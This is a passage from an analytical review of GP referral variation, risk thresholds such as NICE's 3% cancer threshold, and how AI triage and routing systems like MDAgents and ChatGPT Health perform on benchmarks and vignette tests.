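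Ease of access also matters. High referrers said a specialist was easy to reach in 17.8% of their referrals, compared with 5.3% for low referrers. *How do family doctors respond to reduced waiting times for cancer diagnosis in secondary care?* describes an English pilot scheme that sped up diagnosis for some practices. Unadjusted figures show that referrals for suspected bowel cancer rose by 54% in those practices and by 43% in practices outside the scheme. Access to advice can have the opposite effect. In *Strengthening Care for Children*, an Australian trial, paediatricians supported GPs in their own practices, and the share of children's consultations that ended in a hospital referral fell by 0.37 percentage points from a baseline of 2.3%.

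The effect of payment depends on what the doctor is ordering. Rahman, Kirkwood and colleagues (2025), in *Association between primary care physicians' practice models and referral rates to specialists*, studied 9,301 doctors in Ontario. Doctors who worked alone and charged a fee for each service referred 28% to 29% fewer patients to specialists than doctors in team practices, whose income mostly did not depend on how many services they provided. Doctors paid for each service have a financial reason to treat patients themselves rather than refer them.

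Fees seem to have the opposite effect on scans. In *Variations in general practitioners' referrals to low-value MRI examinations in Norway*, Hoff, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) counted scans of the head, lower back and knee, many of which do not benefit patients. GPs with higher hourly fee income had slightly more patients scanned, and salaried GPs had about 5% fewer scanned than those paid partly by fees. GPs whose consultations averaged under 20 minutes had 4% more patients scanned overall and 13% more by private providers. Ordering a scan does not reduce the GP's income, and Norwegian GPs have told researchers that refusing a doubtful request takes longer than granting it.

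None of these studies shows that payment caused the differences. Doctors choose how they work, and those who prefer a team may refer more anyway. The studies still give developers reason to worry about training a model on doctors' referral decisions, because it would also learn the effects of fees and short appointments.

Doctors also differ in how well they tolerate uncertainty. For *General practitioners referring patients to specialists in tertiary healthcare* (2019), Tzartzas, Oberhauser and colleagues held two group discussions with 18 mostly young doctors at a university clinic in Lausanne. The doctors worried about missing something and ending up in the newspapers, but also about looking incompetent if they referred too often. When unsure, they asked a colleague or, if the case was not an emergency, waited to see how it developed.

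These doctors divided cases into clear-cut and complex. They called a case complex when they could not decide whether a specialist would help. Multiple illnesses and treatments often caused this difficulty, but a patient who had multiple illnesses and obviously needed a specialist did not count as complex. Their use of the word is closer to uncertainty than to the number of interacting problems. If other doctors use it the same way, a router trained on doctors' complexity labels may be learning to predict when doctors are unsure whether to refer.

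### How much the patients explain

Some variation in referral rates is expected, since one doctor's patients may be older or sicker than another's. Ringberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients' age, sex and illnesses explained less than 40% of the variation. Practice and GP characteristics explained less than a further 10%, leaving more than half unexplained.

The share of variation that models explain depends on the setting. In *Variation in general practice referral rate to acute medicine services*, Lyall, Beckett and colleagues (2022) examined 42,424 urgent referrals from 88 practices in and around Edinburgh. Their model, in which age and deprivation mattered most, explained 67% of the variation. After adjustment, the quarter of practices with the highest referral rates still referred 2.15 times as many patients as the quarter with the lowest, compared with 2.53 times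 before. In the Norwegian MRI study, the tenth of GPs with the highest rates had three times as many patients scanned as the tenth with the lowest. The models in that study explained only 13% to 18% of the variation, even though they included characteristics of both patients and doctors.

Unexplained variation includes chance, patients' preferences, medical needs that no database records, and differences in doctors' thresholds, so it is not the same as error. These studies cannot measure how much of the variation comes from differences in thresholds.

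The evidence on complexity is mixed, but patient complexity explained little about which doctors referred most in the Ontario and MRI studies. In the Ontario study, doctors whose patients were at least twice as complex as average had a referral rate only 4% to 5% higher. In the MRI study, the GPs with the highest and lowest rates had patients with almost the same burden of long-term illness.

Complexity does seem to matter more for the individual patient. Among patients referred to the Edinburgh hospitals, 52% of those with no serious long-term illness on record needed admission, compared with 88% of those with the heaviest burden of such illness. Most of that gap remained after Lyall and colleagues adjusted for age, deprivation and other factors. This supports counting other illnesses when estimating a patient's risk, but not referring every patient who has several, because everyone in the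 comparison was already ill enough for a GP to want an urgent hospital assessment.

### England's 3% threshold for suspected cancer

English cancer guidance is unusual in stating a threshold. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends urgent referral or testing for symptoms when at least 3% of the patients who see a GP with them have cancer. Exceptions include children and some tests that GPs can order themselves.

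Under the threshold formula, NICE's 3% referral threshold implies a ratio of B to C of about 32, so one needed referral justifies about 32 unneeded ones. Its previous threshold of 5% implies a ratio of 19. According to Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, the 3% threshold came from a consensus of clinicians in 2015, who wanted to find more cancers early without overloading the health service or worrying too many people. NICE did not derive it from estimates of B and C.

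In *The impact of changing risk thresholds*, Moore, Price and colleagues (2021) estimated how lower thresholds would affect demand. They searched the records of 150,921 people aged 40 and over for signs of 11 common cancers.

| Threshold | Unneeded referrals that one needed referral is worth | People eligible per 100,000 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 | 5,682 |
| 2% | 49 | 6,156 |
| 1% | 99 | 12,932 |

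Lowering the threshold to 2% would make only 8% more people eligible, while lowering it to 1% would more than double the number eligible. An operator choosing a threshold for a router would need a similar table for its own patients, because the formula does not show jumps like this.

Individual risk can also vary widely around a 3% average. CA125 is a substance in the blood that can indicate ovarian cancer, and a level of 35 or more counts as abnormal. Nicholson and colleagues report that 9% of women with an abnormal result have ovarian cancer, but the risk is only about 1% at a level of exactly 35. At a level of 38, the risk is 0.6% for a woman of 45 and 3.1% for a woman of 70. A rule that refers every woman with an abnormal result therefore includes many whose risk is well below 3%. Software that estimates each person's risk could apply the threshold more precisely, if its estimates are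 accurate.

Tests differ in cost and harm, which is also a reason not to use one threshold for every cancer. A chest X-ray is cheap and nearly harmless, so it is justified at a lower risk of cancer than an endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the body. NICE's ratio of 32 would not suit the Norwegian out-of-hours patients either, because an emergency admission costs much more than most outpatient tests and a heart attack needs treatment within hours.

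GPs don't apply the 3% threshold mechanically, and the guideline allows them to use their judgement. *Concordance with urgent referral guidelines in patients presenting with any of six 'alarm' features of possible cancer* covers 48,715 people with symptoms or test results such as rectal bleeding or iron-deficiency anaemia. GPs urgently referred 40% of them, and 9.9% of those referred urgently were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Of the 29,045 people GPs did not urgently refer, 3.6% were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

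The GPs clearly picked out the patients at higher risk. But the patients they did not refer still had an average cancer risk above 3%, and accounted for 35% of the cancers. Referring all of them would have meant about 28 referrals per cancer, which is within the 32 that the NICE threshold implies. This figure slightly understates the number of referrals needed, because it counts cancers unrelated to the original symptom.

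### Separating thresholds from skill

Two doctors can refer different numbers of patients because one is more cautious or because one is better at recognising who is ill. Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues (2018) separated these explanations in *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*. They gave 216 English GPs 44 short written cases of people who might have lung cancer. Half the cases had a calculated risk high enough to justify urgent referral. The GPs referred 46% of those cases and 23% of the others.

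The researchers used *signal detection theory*, which works out two numbers from a doctor's rate of correct referrals, H, and rate of unneeded referrals, F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The first number, d′, measures how well the doctor tells the two kinds of case apart. It is 0 for someone who guesses, and its maximum in practice is about 4. The second, c, measures how reluctant the doctor is to refer.

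The average d′ was a modest 0.77, and individual GPs ranged from slightly below 0 to 1.91. The average c was 0.5, so the GPs leaned towards not referring. A doctor with these averages would refer about 45% of the cases that need it and 19% of those that do not. Lowering that doctor's threshold to a c of −0.25 would raise these figures to 74% and 45%, so the doctor would miss fewer cases but make more unnecessary referrals. Better discrimination can reduce both errors. A doctor with the best GP's d′ and a c of 0.5 would refer 68% of the cases that need it and 7% of the others.

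GPs from practices where a high share of urgent referrals turned out to be cancer were more reluctant to refer, but no better at telling which patients needed it. A developer who judged a router by its positive predictive value could likewise mistake reluctance to refer for accuracy, and favour a router that misses patients who need a clinician.

Real consultations give GPs more information than these cases did. Each patient had at most two symptoms, and the researchers left out coughing up blood because every GP would have referred for it. The low average d′ is therefore partly a result of the test's design. Still, Lewis and Burton cite an analysis of national data that supports the same conclusion, in which differences in threshold explained the variation in cancer referrals better than differences in accuracy did.

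### Cancer referral rates and survival

If some practices refer too few patients, their patients with cancer should do worse. Møller, Gildea and colleagues tested this in *Use of the English urgent referral pathway for suspected cancer and mortality* (2015), using data on 215,284 people whose cancer was diagnosed or first treated in 2009, when the old guidance applied. They classed 8,049 practices by how often they made urgent referrals and by the share of their cancer patients who had come through that route.

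Cancer patients at the practices that used urgent referral least had a 7% higher death rate over four years than those at practices with intermediate use, while patients at the practices that used it most had a 4% lower rate. By the end of that period, 52% of patients at low-use practices had died, compared with 49% at intermediate-use practices and 47% at high-use practices. If the low-use practices had matched the intermediate ones, about 2,400 more of their patients might have been alive at that point. The pattern held for the main types of cancer except breast cancer, which screening often finds before a GP does.

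The share of a practice's urgent referrals that turned out to be cancer was not associated with patients' survival. This fits what Kostopoulou and colleagues later found about individual GPs.

Part of the difference in survival may come from how it is measured. Researchers count survival from the date of diagnosis, so finding a tumour three months earlier adds three months even if the patient dies no later. Møller and colleagues cite a later study in which practices that referred more had fewer patients with advanced cancer, which suggests that at least some of the benefit is real. Practices that refer readily may also be better in other ways. Low-referring practices were probably missing chances to help, but 2,400 is better read as an upper estimate of avoidable deaths.

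### Doctors as a standard for AI

There is a reasonable case for treating doctors' decisions as a usable standard, because their referral rates closely follow how dangerous a condition is. Blinkenberg, Hetlevik and colleagues (2022), in *Reasons for acute referrals to hospital from general practitioners*, found that out-of-hours doctors sent 79% of patients with suspected appendicitis to hospital, 78% with suspected stroke and 37% with unexplained chest pain, but only 5% with acute bronchitis and 3% with urinary infections. Doctors largely agree about the clearest cases, and an AI system that disagreed with them on those cases would probably be wrong.

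These percentages flatter doctors somewhat, because the doctor who makes the referral also records the diagnosis. Someone whose appendicitis the doctor fails to recognise goes down as having stomach ache. The agreement also gives little help with borderline cases, which are the ones that depend on a threshold. In those cases, the decision varies with the doctor's experience, fear of a mistake and access to specialists, and probably with how the doctor earns a living. (Doctors also disagree about how complex a case is, so asking them for complexity labels would not solve the problem.)

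The evidence therefore suggests that doctors have no agreed threshold for software to copy. A model trained on their decisions would learn an average of their different thresholds, which nobody deliberately chose, and the studies of older Norwegians and of English cancer patients both suggest that this average may be too high. The average also depends on the setting. Norwegian out-of-hours doctors sent 11% of patients to hospital as emergencies, while GPs sent about 1% of those they saw in their ordinary work, much of which is routine follow-up. A model that learned to refer at the out-of-hours rate would send far too many patients to hospital if a daytime practice used it.

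Doctors' records are more useful as a benchmark for results. An operator can set a threshold openly, as NICE did, and then check whether the router finds more serious illness than doctors do at the same referral rate. On patients like those in the 2023 Norwegian study, a router that refers 94 people per 1,000 would beat the medium-low group only if more than 5.5 of those 94 had one of the four critical conditions. This would be hard for software that works from text, because the Norwegian doctors could press on a sore abdomen or listen to a chest before deciding.

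## How software assigns complexity levels, and benchmark tests

The easiest way for a developer to get a complexity label is to ask a language model for one, as in MDAgents, an early design from 2024. MDAgents has no referral threshold, does not estimate the patient's risk and uses no data on doctors' past referrals. The label determines how much computing goes into an answer, and most of the evidence for it comes from exam questions.

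### How MDAgents sorts a question

MDAgents first gives the question to a model instructed to act as a general practitioner, which Kim and colleagues call the moderator. The moderator assigns the question one of three complexity levels, and that level determines which software answers it.

| Label | Definition in the moderator's instructions | What answers the question | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
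| Low | A GP can answer without relying heavily on specialists | One agent, shown three worked examples | 15 seconds |
| Moderate | A GP can answer in consultation with a specialist | A team of agents that discuss the question | 96 seconds |
| High | Specialists from several departments have to work together | A sequence of teams, each of which writes a report | 226 seconds |

An agent is a language model instructed to play a role, such as a cardiologist. Another model chooses which specialties to include. For moderate-complexity cases, the team exchanges messages for a limited number of rounds. After any round that ends in disagreement, the moderator reads the discussion and gives each agent feedback. When the discussion is over, a final model answers. For high-complexity cases, an initial assessment team, diagnostic teams and a review team report in that order, and a final model answers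 from all the reports.

Every tier consists only of software, so a "high" label adds about three and a half minutes of computing but does not involve a human. The moderator sets the label only once, before any agent has worked on the question, so a single agent cannot request a team if the question proves harder than it looked.

Even the lowest level is defined on the assumption that a GP is handling the case, because the moderator judges whether the GP would need help from specialists. A "low" rating therefore doesn't mean that a case is safe without a doctor. The man with the sore calf is a low case by this definition because a GP can deal with him without specialists, but the GP would have to examine his leg and order tests. The woman renewing her tablets is harder to place because she has several chronic conditions, all of them stable, and a longer description of the levels in the paper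 lists stable chronic conditions under low and multiple chronic conditions under high.

### How much the sorting helps

Kim and colleagues compared MDAgents, which sorts questions by complexity, with versions that handled every question the same way. On text questions, MDAgents was right 81.2% of the time. Accuracy was 64.2% when every question went to a single agent, 71.6% when they all went to a team, and 65.8% when they all went to the sequence of teams. The sequence of teams was therefore hardly more accurate than the single agent, and the extra deliberation must have made some answers worse.

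The size of the gain is suspicious, though. The moderator labelled 64% of the text questions high, and the sequence of teams answered those questions whether the system sorted or always used that sequence. Apart from random variation between runs, the 15.4-point gap between these two versions must then come from the other 36% of questions. Accuracy on those would have to be about 43 points higher with one agent or one team than with the sequence of teams. Either the sequence of teams greatly reduces accuracy on easier questions, or something else reduced the accuracy of the versions that did not sort.

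There is some evidence of the latter. Averaging the six text benchmarks in the paper's main results gives about 72% for GPT-4 working alone with a few worked examples. The single-agent version has nearly the same set-up but scored only 64.2%. Sorting adds about nine points to the 72% figure, compared with 17 to the single-agent score.

Comparisons with other methods also suggest a smaller benefit. MDAgents scored highest on seven of ten benchmarks, beating the best rival by one to five points. Each benchmark sample had 50 questions, so a single answer was worth two points, although the researchers averaged over three runs. A more convincing test used the full set of 1,273 US licensing exam questions in the MedQA benchmark, with the cheaper GPT-4o mini. MDAgents scored 83.6%, compared with 80.2% for the best rival team method and 77.2% for the best single-agent method. The researchers estimated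 that running all their benchmarks in full would cost about three times as much with MDAgents as with one model reasoning step by step.

Sorting by complexity thus probably helps software answer exam questions. Kim and colleagues also tested whether the moderator picks the right level, using 25 MedQA questions. They had the system answer each question ten times at each level and noted which level gave the correct answer most often. The moderator chose that level about 81% of the time, the second-best level 11% of the time and the worst level 8% of the time.

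The 81% is imprecise because it is based on only 25 questions. Ten attempts per level are also too few to identify the best level reliably, since a level with a true success rate of 80% will usually produce six to ten correct answers. The best level also depends on how the developers built each one. On image questions labelled high, accuracy was 45% when agents worked in sequence with discussion and 59% when they worked in parallel with discussion. Switching from sequence to parallel could therefore make "high" the best level for more questions, even if the questions stayed the same.

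A bigger problem for referral is that the test checks only whether the moderator picks the level at which the software is most accurate, not whether that accuracy is good enough. Suppose the system gets a question right 20% of the time at the low level, 30% at moderate and 25% at high. The moderator passes the test by answering "moderate", but the software will still be wrong 70% of the time, so the question should go to a doctor.

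### Doctors' ratings of complexity

An appendix to the same paper compares the models' labels with doctors' labels. Three physicians rated 50 MedQA questions as low, moderate or high in complexity. Two had two years of training in internal medicine, and the third was a general physician.

The raters' agreement was weak, although Kim and colleagues call it moderate. The *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly about which questions are more complex and about 0 when their ratings have nothing in common, was 0.27. Its plausible range was −0.14 to 0.55, so the data are compatible with no agreement.

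The figure also describes the average of three physicians' ratings, which is more reliable than one physician's rating. If R is the intraclass correlation for the average of k raters, the figure for a single rater is

R ÷ [k − (k − 1)R]

With R at 0.27 and k at 3, this comes to 0.11. If a developer had one doctor label training cases for complexity, the labels would mostly reflect that doctor's habits and chance.

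The researchers then asked four models to rate the same questions and compared the results with the physicians' majority view.

| Model | Correlation with the physicians' majority |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.11 |

With 50 questions, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.28 in either direction, so none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. They also don't show that any of the four models is better at the task than another.

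The physicians' unreliable ratings partly explain the low correlations, because even a perfect model cannot closely match an unreliable measure. If the physicians' combined rating has a reliability of 0.27, the highest correlation to expect from any model is about the square root of that, or 0.52. All four models fell well short of 0.52, but a correlation near zero is weaker evidence against them than it would be if the physicians had agreed.

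### How both results can be true

A model can pick the best level 81% of the time even though its ratings have almost no relation to doctors' ratings, partly because the two tests measure different things. The first measures whether the model picks the level of software that gets the most answers right, while the second compares its ratings with doctors' views on when they would want help. The small samples may also explain some of the difference.

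The numbers in this table are invented. They show how a moderator could do perfectly on one test and fail the other.

| Question | One agent | One team | Sequence of teams | Best level for software | Doctors' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a rare syndrome from a textbook description | 95% | 90% | 80% | Low | High |
| Work out a child's drug dose in several steps | 60% | 90% | 75% | Moderate | Low |
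| Choose the next test when one detail is misleading | 50% | 65% | 80% | High | Moderate |

A moderator that always chose the best level would disagree with the doctors on all of these questions. Few GPs see a given rare syndrome, so they would call a specialist, but the medical literature used to train a model may include many descriptions of it. A GP with a calculator may find the dose easy to work out, but a single agent can make a mistake that a second agent would catch.

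The doctors' label describes what doctors find hard, so it is not necessarily the better guide to referral. The learning-to-defer rule requires knowing how well both the software and the clinician would do on a case, and neither label measures both.

Exam questions widen the gap, because the complexity of a question can differ from the complexity of the patient in it. In one example from the MDAgents paper, a 70-year-old man with stomach cancer has wasted away to 47 kg, and the question asks which signalling protein is causing the wasting. A doctor classed the question as low complexity because GPs are expected to know the underlying science. The man himself needs specialists, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

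The researchers used another definition of complexity when they described their benchmarks. They rated three of the text sets low, largely because the questions contained only text, and two of the image sets moderate because they combined text and images. The moderator labelled 64% of text questions high and 55% of image questions low. The paper thus has at least three definitions of complexity, based on question format, the model's judgement and the physicians' judgement, and they do not match.

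### Separating risk from complexity

Several of the same researchers later built a system in which agents rate risk directly. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, describe up to six agents arranged in three tiers, with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. One model decides which kinds of expertise a case needs, and another assigns each agent to a tier according to the complexity and risk of the case. Each agent then produces four things:

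- a risk level (low, medium, high or critical)
- a confidence score between 0 and 1 for that risk level
- its reasons in writing
- a yes-or-no flag for escalation

A single flag or a joint decision by the tier is enough to start an escalation. The tier above then accepts the case or sends it back down with feedback. Either way, a final agent reads all the opinions and produces the system's assessment.

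Having several agents check each case increases the share of dangerous cases that are escalated, but letting the second tier reject cases reduces it. Suppose the first tier has three agents and each flags 70% of dangerous cases. If their mistakes are independent, together they will flag 97% (1 − 0.3³). If the second tier accepts 90% of those, it will accept 88% of all dangerous cases. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because agents built on the same model will tend to overlook the same things. If all three always missed the same cases, together they would flag only 70%, and the second tier would accept 63%.

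Refusals can limit false alarms, which accumulate when several agents can flag a case. If each of the three agents wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases, together they could flag as many as 27%. But refusing a correct flag can cause a missed referral, so an operator would need to review a sample of refused cases as well as cleared ones.

This design suits the man with the sore calf better than MDAgents does. His case is simple, but an agent can still rate it high-risk because of the flight and flag it. But the system chooses all its agents at the start and cannot add more later. If the router classifies his question as simple and selects only first-tier agents, there is no higher tier to receive the flag.

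The system also has no numerical risk threshold. Agents weigh the circumstances in their written reasoning, then decide whether to flag. An operator who had calculated that patients should see a clinician at a 2.5% risk could not set that threshold in the system.

### What the triage score measures

On a benchmark called Medical Triage, Tiered Agentic Oversight scored 62.0%. Two methods tied for second at 57.1%, and one of them was a single model with extra safety instructions in its prompt. MDAgents scored 53.8%, almost the same as the 53.2% for a single model with no special instructions. All of them used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so on this test MDAgents' sorting by complexity did not noticeably improve on asking a fairly strong model directly.

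The benchmark's name is misleading. Its 62 scenarios each require a decision about how to allocate care, and each possible answer reflects a principle such as fairness, risk aversion or doing the most good overall. A model scores well by choosing the answer that fits the principle it was told to follow, so the test does not measure whether the model can tell who is urgently ill. The 4.9-point lead is equivalent to only about three scenarios.

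In other experiments in the paper, putting the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones above worked almost as well as using the strongest everywhere, while the reverse order was less safe. This is some evidence against saving money by having cheap models do the first sorting.

Kim and colleagues also found that removing the first tier's agents reduced safety more than removing those of any other tier. The comparison is less informative because the tiers differed in size. The first had three agents, half the system, while the third had one. In addition, the test measured how models respond to unethical medical requests, which is a different skill from recognising a sick patient.

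### When the system asks for a human

Unlike MDAgents, Tiered Agentic Oversight can request review by a clinician. Kim and colleagues found that the agents' confidence tended to be higher rather than lower in cases where the system made this request. Confidence scores above about 0.90 came mostly from cases that the agents rated as high or critical risk.

This is less strange than it sounds, because the score is an agent's confidence in its risk rating. An agent that is 95% sure a case is critical has an excellent reason to call a doctor, and one that is 95% sure a case is harmless has an excellent reason not to. Chow's rule would keep both cases, whereas the threshold formula would refer the first. (Whether the confidence scores deserve any trust is another matter.)

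The finding shows when the system requested help but not whether the requests were justified. In a small study that gives some indication, six doctors read 20 triage scenarios and chose what they would do in each. For each scenario, they then saw the agents' risk ratings and escalation decisions and the system's recommendation, and rated three things about them.

| What the doctors rated | Intraclass correlation for the panel's average |
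|---|---|
| Whether human oversight was necessary | 0.61 |
| Whether the system's output was appropriate | 0.26 |
| How confident they were that it had dealt with the safety risks | −0.10 |

The researchers describe the last two results as "poor to no agreement". The MDAgents paper calls its 0.27 for complexity moderate, but that figure is almost identical to the 0.26, and "poor" describes both better.

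The 0.61 for oversight is more encouraging, but it applies to ratings averaged over six doctors, while the complexity figure applies to ratings averaged over only three. For a single doctor, the same formula gives agreement of about 0.21 on the need for oversight and 0.11 on complexity. Doctors may therefore find it somewhat easier to agree on whether a person should look at a case than on how complex it is. The evidence is thin, since the two studies used different doctors and different cases, and neither figure is high. Even so, it suggests that a developer collecting labels should ask doctors directly whether a case needs a clinician.

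Adding the doctors' feedback raised the system's accuracy on the 20 triage scenarios from 40% to 60%, or from eight correct answers to 12. The feedback seems to have corrected some mistakes, but without it the system got most of the scenarios wrong.

### A complexity scale for whole cases

AI Consilium, a 2026 benchmark, rates the complexity of the patient's case rather than the difficulty of a question about it. Teams of agents write second opinions on difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Bokov and colleagues had six physicians rate complexity from 0 (low) to 3 (very high) based on competing hypotheses, interacting problems, incomplete or conflicting data, and uncertainty across specialties.

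Only the second of these is complexity in the sense of interacting problems. The other three are mainly about uncertainty, so the man with the sore calf could plausibly score at least as high as the renewal patient. For a router, this score would be an improvement on most complexity scales, but it would also be harder to interpret, because a 2 could mean a complicated patient with a known illness or a simple patient with an unknown one.

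AI Consilium uses the scale to describe cases, not to route them, but its results show that its teams of agents did not adapt to complexity without being told to. In each case, agents playing different specialists reviewed a draft report and voted on whether to accept it, for up to five rounds. More disagreement should have led to more rounds, but complex cases took no more rounds than simpler ones.

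| Review rounds | Reports | Average complexity (0–3) | Average quality (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,214 | 2.15 | 2.53 |
| Two | 1,377 | 2.13 | 2.42 |
| Three or more | 449 | 2.16 | 2.44 |

The number of rounds depended much more on the model. Agents running on GPT-5.6-Sol unanimously accepted about 80% of reports in the first round, while those running on Qwen3.5-27B never did. Team size hardly varied either. The models could choose from one to five specialists for each case, but they chose five 83% of the time and never chose one.

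This is a weak test of whether disagreement reveals complexity, because the average complexity rating was above 2 ("high") and there were few easy cases for comparison. The complexity ratings in the table also came from an automated judge, which Bokov and colleagues tuned to match physicians on the other criteria they tested but not on complexity. Still, these results don't support referring cases whenever agents disagree, and a developer who did so would get very different referral rates from different models.

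Agreement between agents is not a good reason to clear a case either, because agents that share a model can easily agree on the same mistake. The agents eventually reached consensus on 98% of reports, yet 63% of the final clinical conclusions that the judge scored received a 0 or 1 out of 3. That percentage is rough, since the judge's scores for conclusions differed from the physicians' by an average of 1.7 points.

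Large teams of agents may not justify the extra computation. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues in which systems of agents were only moderately more accurate than single models but processed more than ten times as much text. If that holds for newer models, there will be less reason to sort cases between levels of software, and the remaining decision will be whether to involve a person.

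### Putting a clinician in the top tier

Some 2026 designs do send cases to people. The layered system in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* uses risk and ambiguity to decide when a person should step in, and Sentinel, the agent that reads home measurements, uses urgency, so neither relies on complexity alone.

A developer could also adapt MDAgents by replacing its top tier with a doctor. If the moderator labelled 64% of patients' messages high complexity, as it did with text questions, 10,000 messages a month would produce 6,400 referrals, far more than the 2,500 appointments in the earlier example. Real messages are mostly simpler than exam questions, so the share would probably be lower. But the system would probably not refer the man with the sore calf, whose case is low complexity by the moderator's definition.

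The 25-question test suggests a better way to produce labels. A developer could run each case several times at every level of software, have clinicians handle the same case independently, and weigh each mistake by the harm it would do. The correct label would be the pathway that the learning-to-defer rule selects. This would be expensive because clinicians would have to work through every case, even the easy ones. It would also require new benchmarks, because the multiple-choice tests used for MDAgents give no credit for referring a question to a doctor when the system is likely to get it wrong.

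## Vignette experiments on urgency

Vignette experiments test referral more directly than exam questions do, because the model has to recommend how soon the patient should get care. Researchers write a short case, doctors agree on how urgent it is, and the researchers compare the model's recommendation with the doctors' judgment. The best-known experiment tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to answer the public's health questions. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), OpenAI reported within weeks of the launch that about 40 million people a day were using it. No clinician checks its answers first, so it is already a very large automated pathway.

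### The ChatGPT Health experiment

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. Three physicians independently assigned the resulting 60 vignettes to four levels, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Half the vignettes had one correct level, and for the other half, the edge cases, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

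The researchers ran each vignette in 16 variations, for 960 responses in total. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as lack of insurance made care hard to get. They instructed the tool to give a short explanation, a single letter and a confidence score, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

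The table covers the 30 vignettes with one correct level.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 8 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% under-triage rate for emergencies attracted most of the attention, but it comes from only two illnesses. The four emergency vignettes were two versions of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in five of 32.

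The researchers later added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart. The tool sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. Across all six illnesses, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 responses (17%). Both 52% and 17% depend on which illnesses the researchers chose, so neither is the error rate for emergencies in general. One reviewer wrote in the study's published *Peer Review File* that 960 responses overstated the amount of testing, because most of the variations hardly changed the answers.

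The signs of a stroke are usually plain when the patient asks for help, but the asthma and ketoacidosis patients still seemed fairly well. They were in danger because of how their illness was likely to develop. Neither case was complex, since each patient had one known disease and faced one decision. A router that sorted cases by complexity would probably have kept both on the automated pathway.

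### One missed emergency

The asthma patient described in the study's supplement is a 36-year-old man who has been wheezing for 12 hours. He has used his rescue inhaler four times, with only partial relief. His oxygen level is slightly low, at 93% to 94%, and he can blow out air at only 62% of his personal best speed. The carbon dioxide in his blood is slightly high. People breathe fast during an asthma attack, which normally lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that he is tiring and may soon be unable to breathe well enough.

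The physicians chose the emergency department for the patient. In 13 of 16 variations, ChatGPT Health told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. One response called the carbon dioxide level "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but added that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure. Others noted that he could speak in full sentences and was not straining his neck muscles to breathe.

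Those observations accurately described his condition at that moment, but twelve hours of wheezing despite repeated treatment suggested that he might get worse before a doctor saw him. The tool's explanation included this important fact, so better questions at intake would not have prevented the error.

Test results may even have made the tool more likely to miss ketoacidosis. It sent that patient to the emergency department in all 16 variations that gave only symptoms, but in only 11 of the 16 that included blood tests. In some of the wrong answers, it described his normal potassium and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) as reassuring, although his other results met the definition of ketoacidosis. This is weak evidence that more data can mislead the tool, because it comes from one illness and very similar prompts.

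### Late referrals and missed referrals

All 33 responses that under-triaged an emergency still recommended seeing a doctor within two days, so they were dangerous errors about urgency rather than missed referrals.

The study's counts show how well the tool would have done if it only had to choose between home and a clinician. In 352 responses, the patient needed a doctor at some point, and the tool recommended staying at home in at most ten of them, a sensitivity of at least 97%. But it also told most patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, so its specificity was only 35%. When those patients gave only symptoms, as most real users would, specificity fell to 5%.

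A sore throat case accounts for some of these unneeded referrals. The tool recommended seeing a doctor within 48 hours in 13 of the 16 variations without a strep test, and in none of the 16 with a negative test. The physicians thought the patient could stay at home either way. Still, the tool was responding to real uncertainty about the cause, which a cheap test removed.

ChatGPT Health therefore referred people readily but sometimes set the deadline too late. Lowering its referral threshold would produce more unneeded referrals without helping the asthma patient, whom it had already told to see a doctor. A router needs a separate threshold for sending people to emergency care.

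One edge case resembles that of the man with the sore calf. The patient has swelling in one calf after long-haul travel, and the physicians accepted either C or D. Across the 12 scenarios with those two acceptable levels, only about two of 384 responses were not urgent enough, so at least 30 of the 32 responses about the calf must have been acceptable. This is encouraging, but unlike the patient in the vignette, the man with the sore calf reports no swelling, and he asks which stretches would help rather than how urgently to act.

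### When someone plays down the symptoms

In the edge cases, the tool's recommendation differed from its usual answer for that vignette in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) when nobody had played down the symptoms, and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) when a friend or relative had.

Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 36.6. The odds of a change are the number of responses that changed divided by the number that did not. Calculated from the totals, the odds ratio is

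(32 ÷ 208) ÷ (8 ÷ 232) ≈ 4.5

The tool changed its answer four times as often (an increase of ten percentage points), not 11.7 times. The published figure of 11.7 is higher because it estimates the effect within a single vignette, and the tool's answer was much easier to change on some vignettes than on others.

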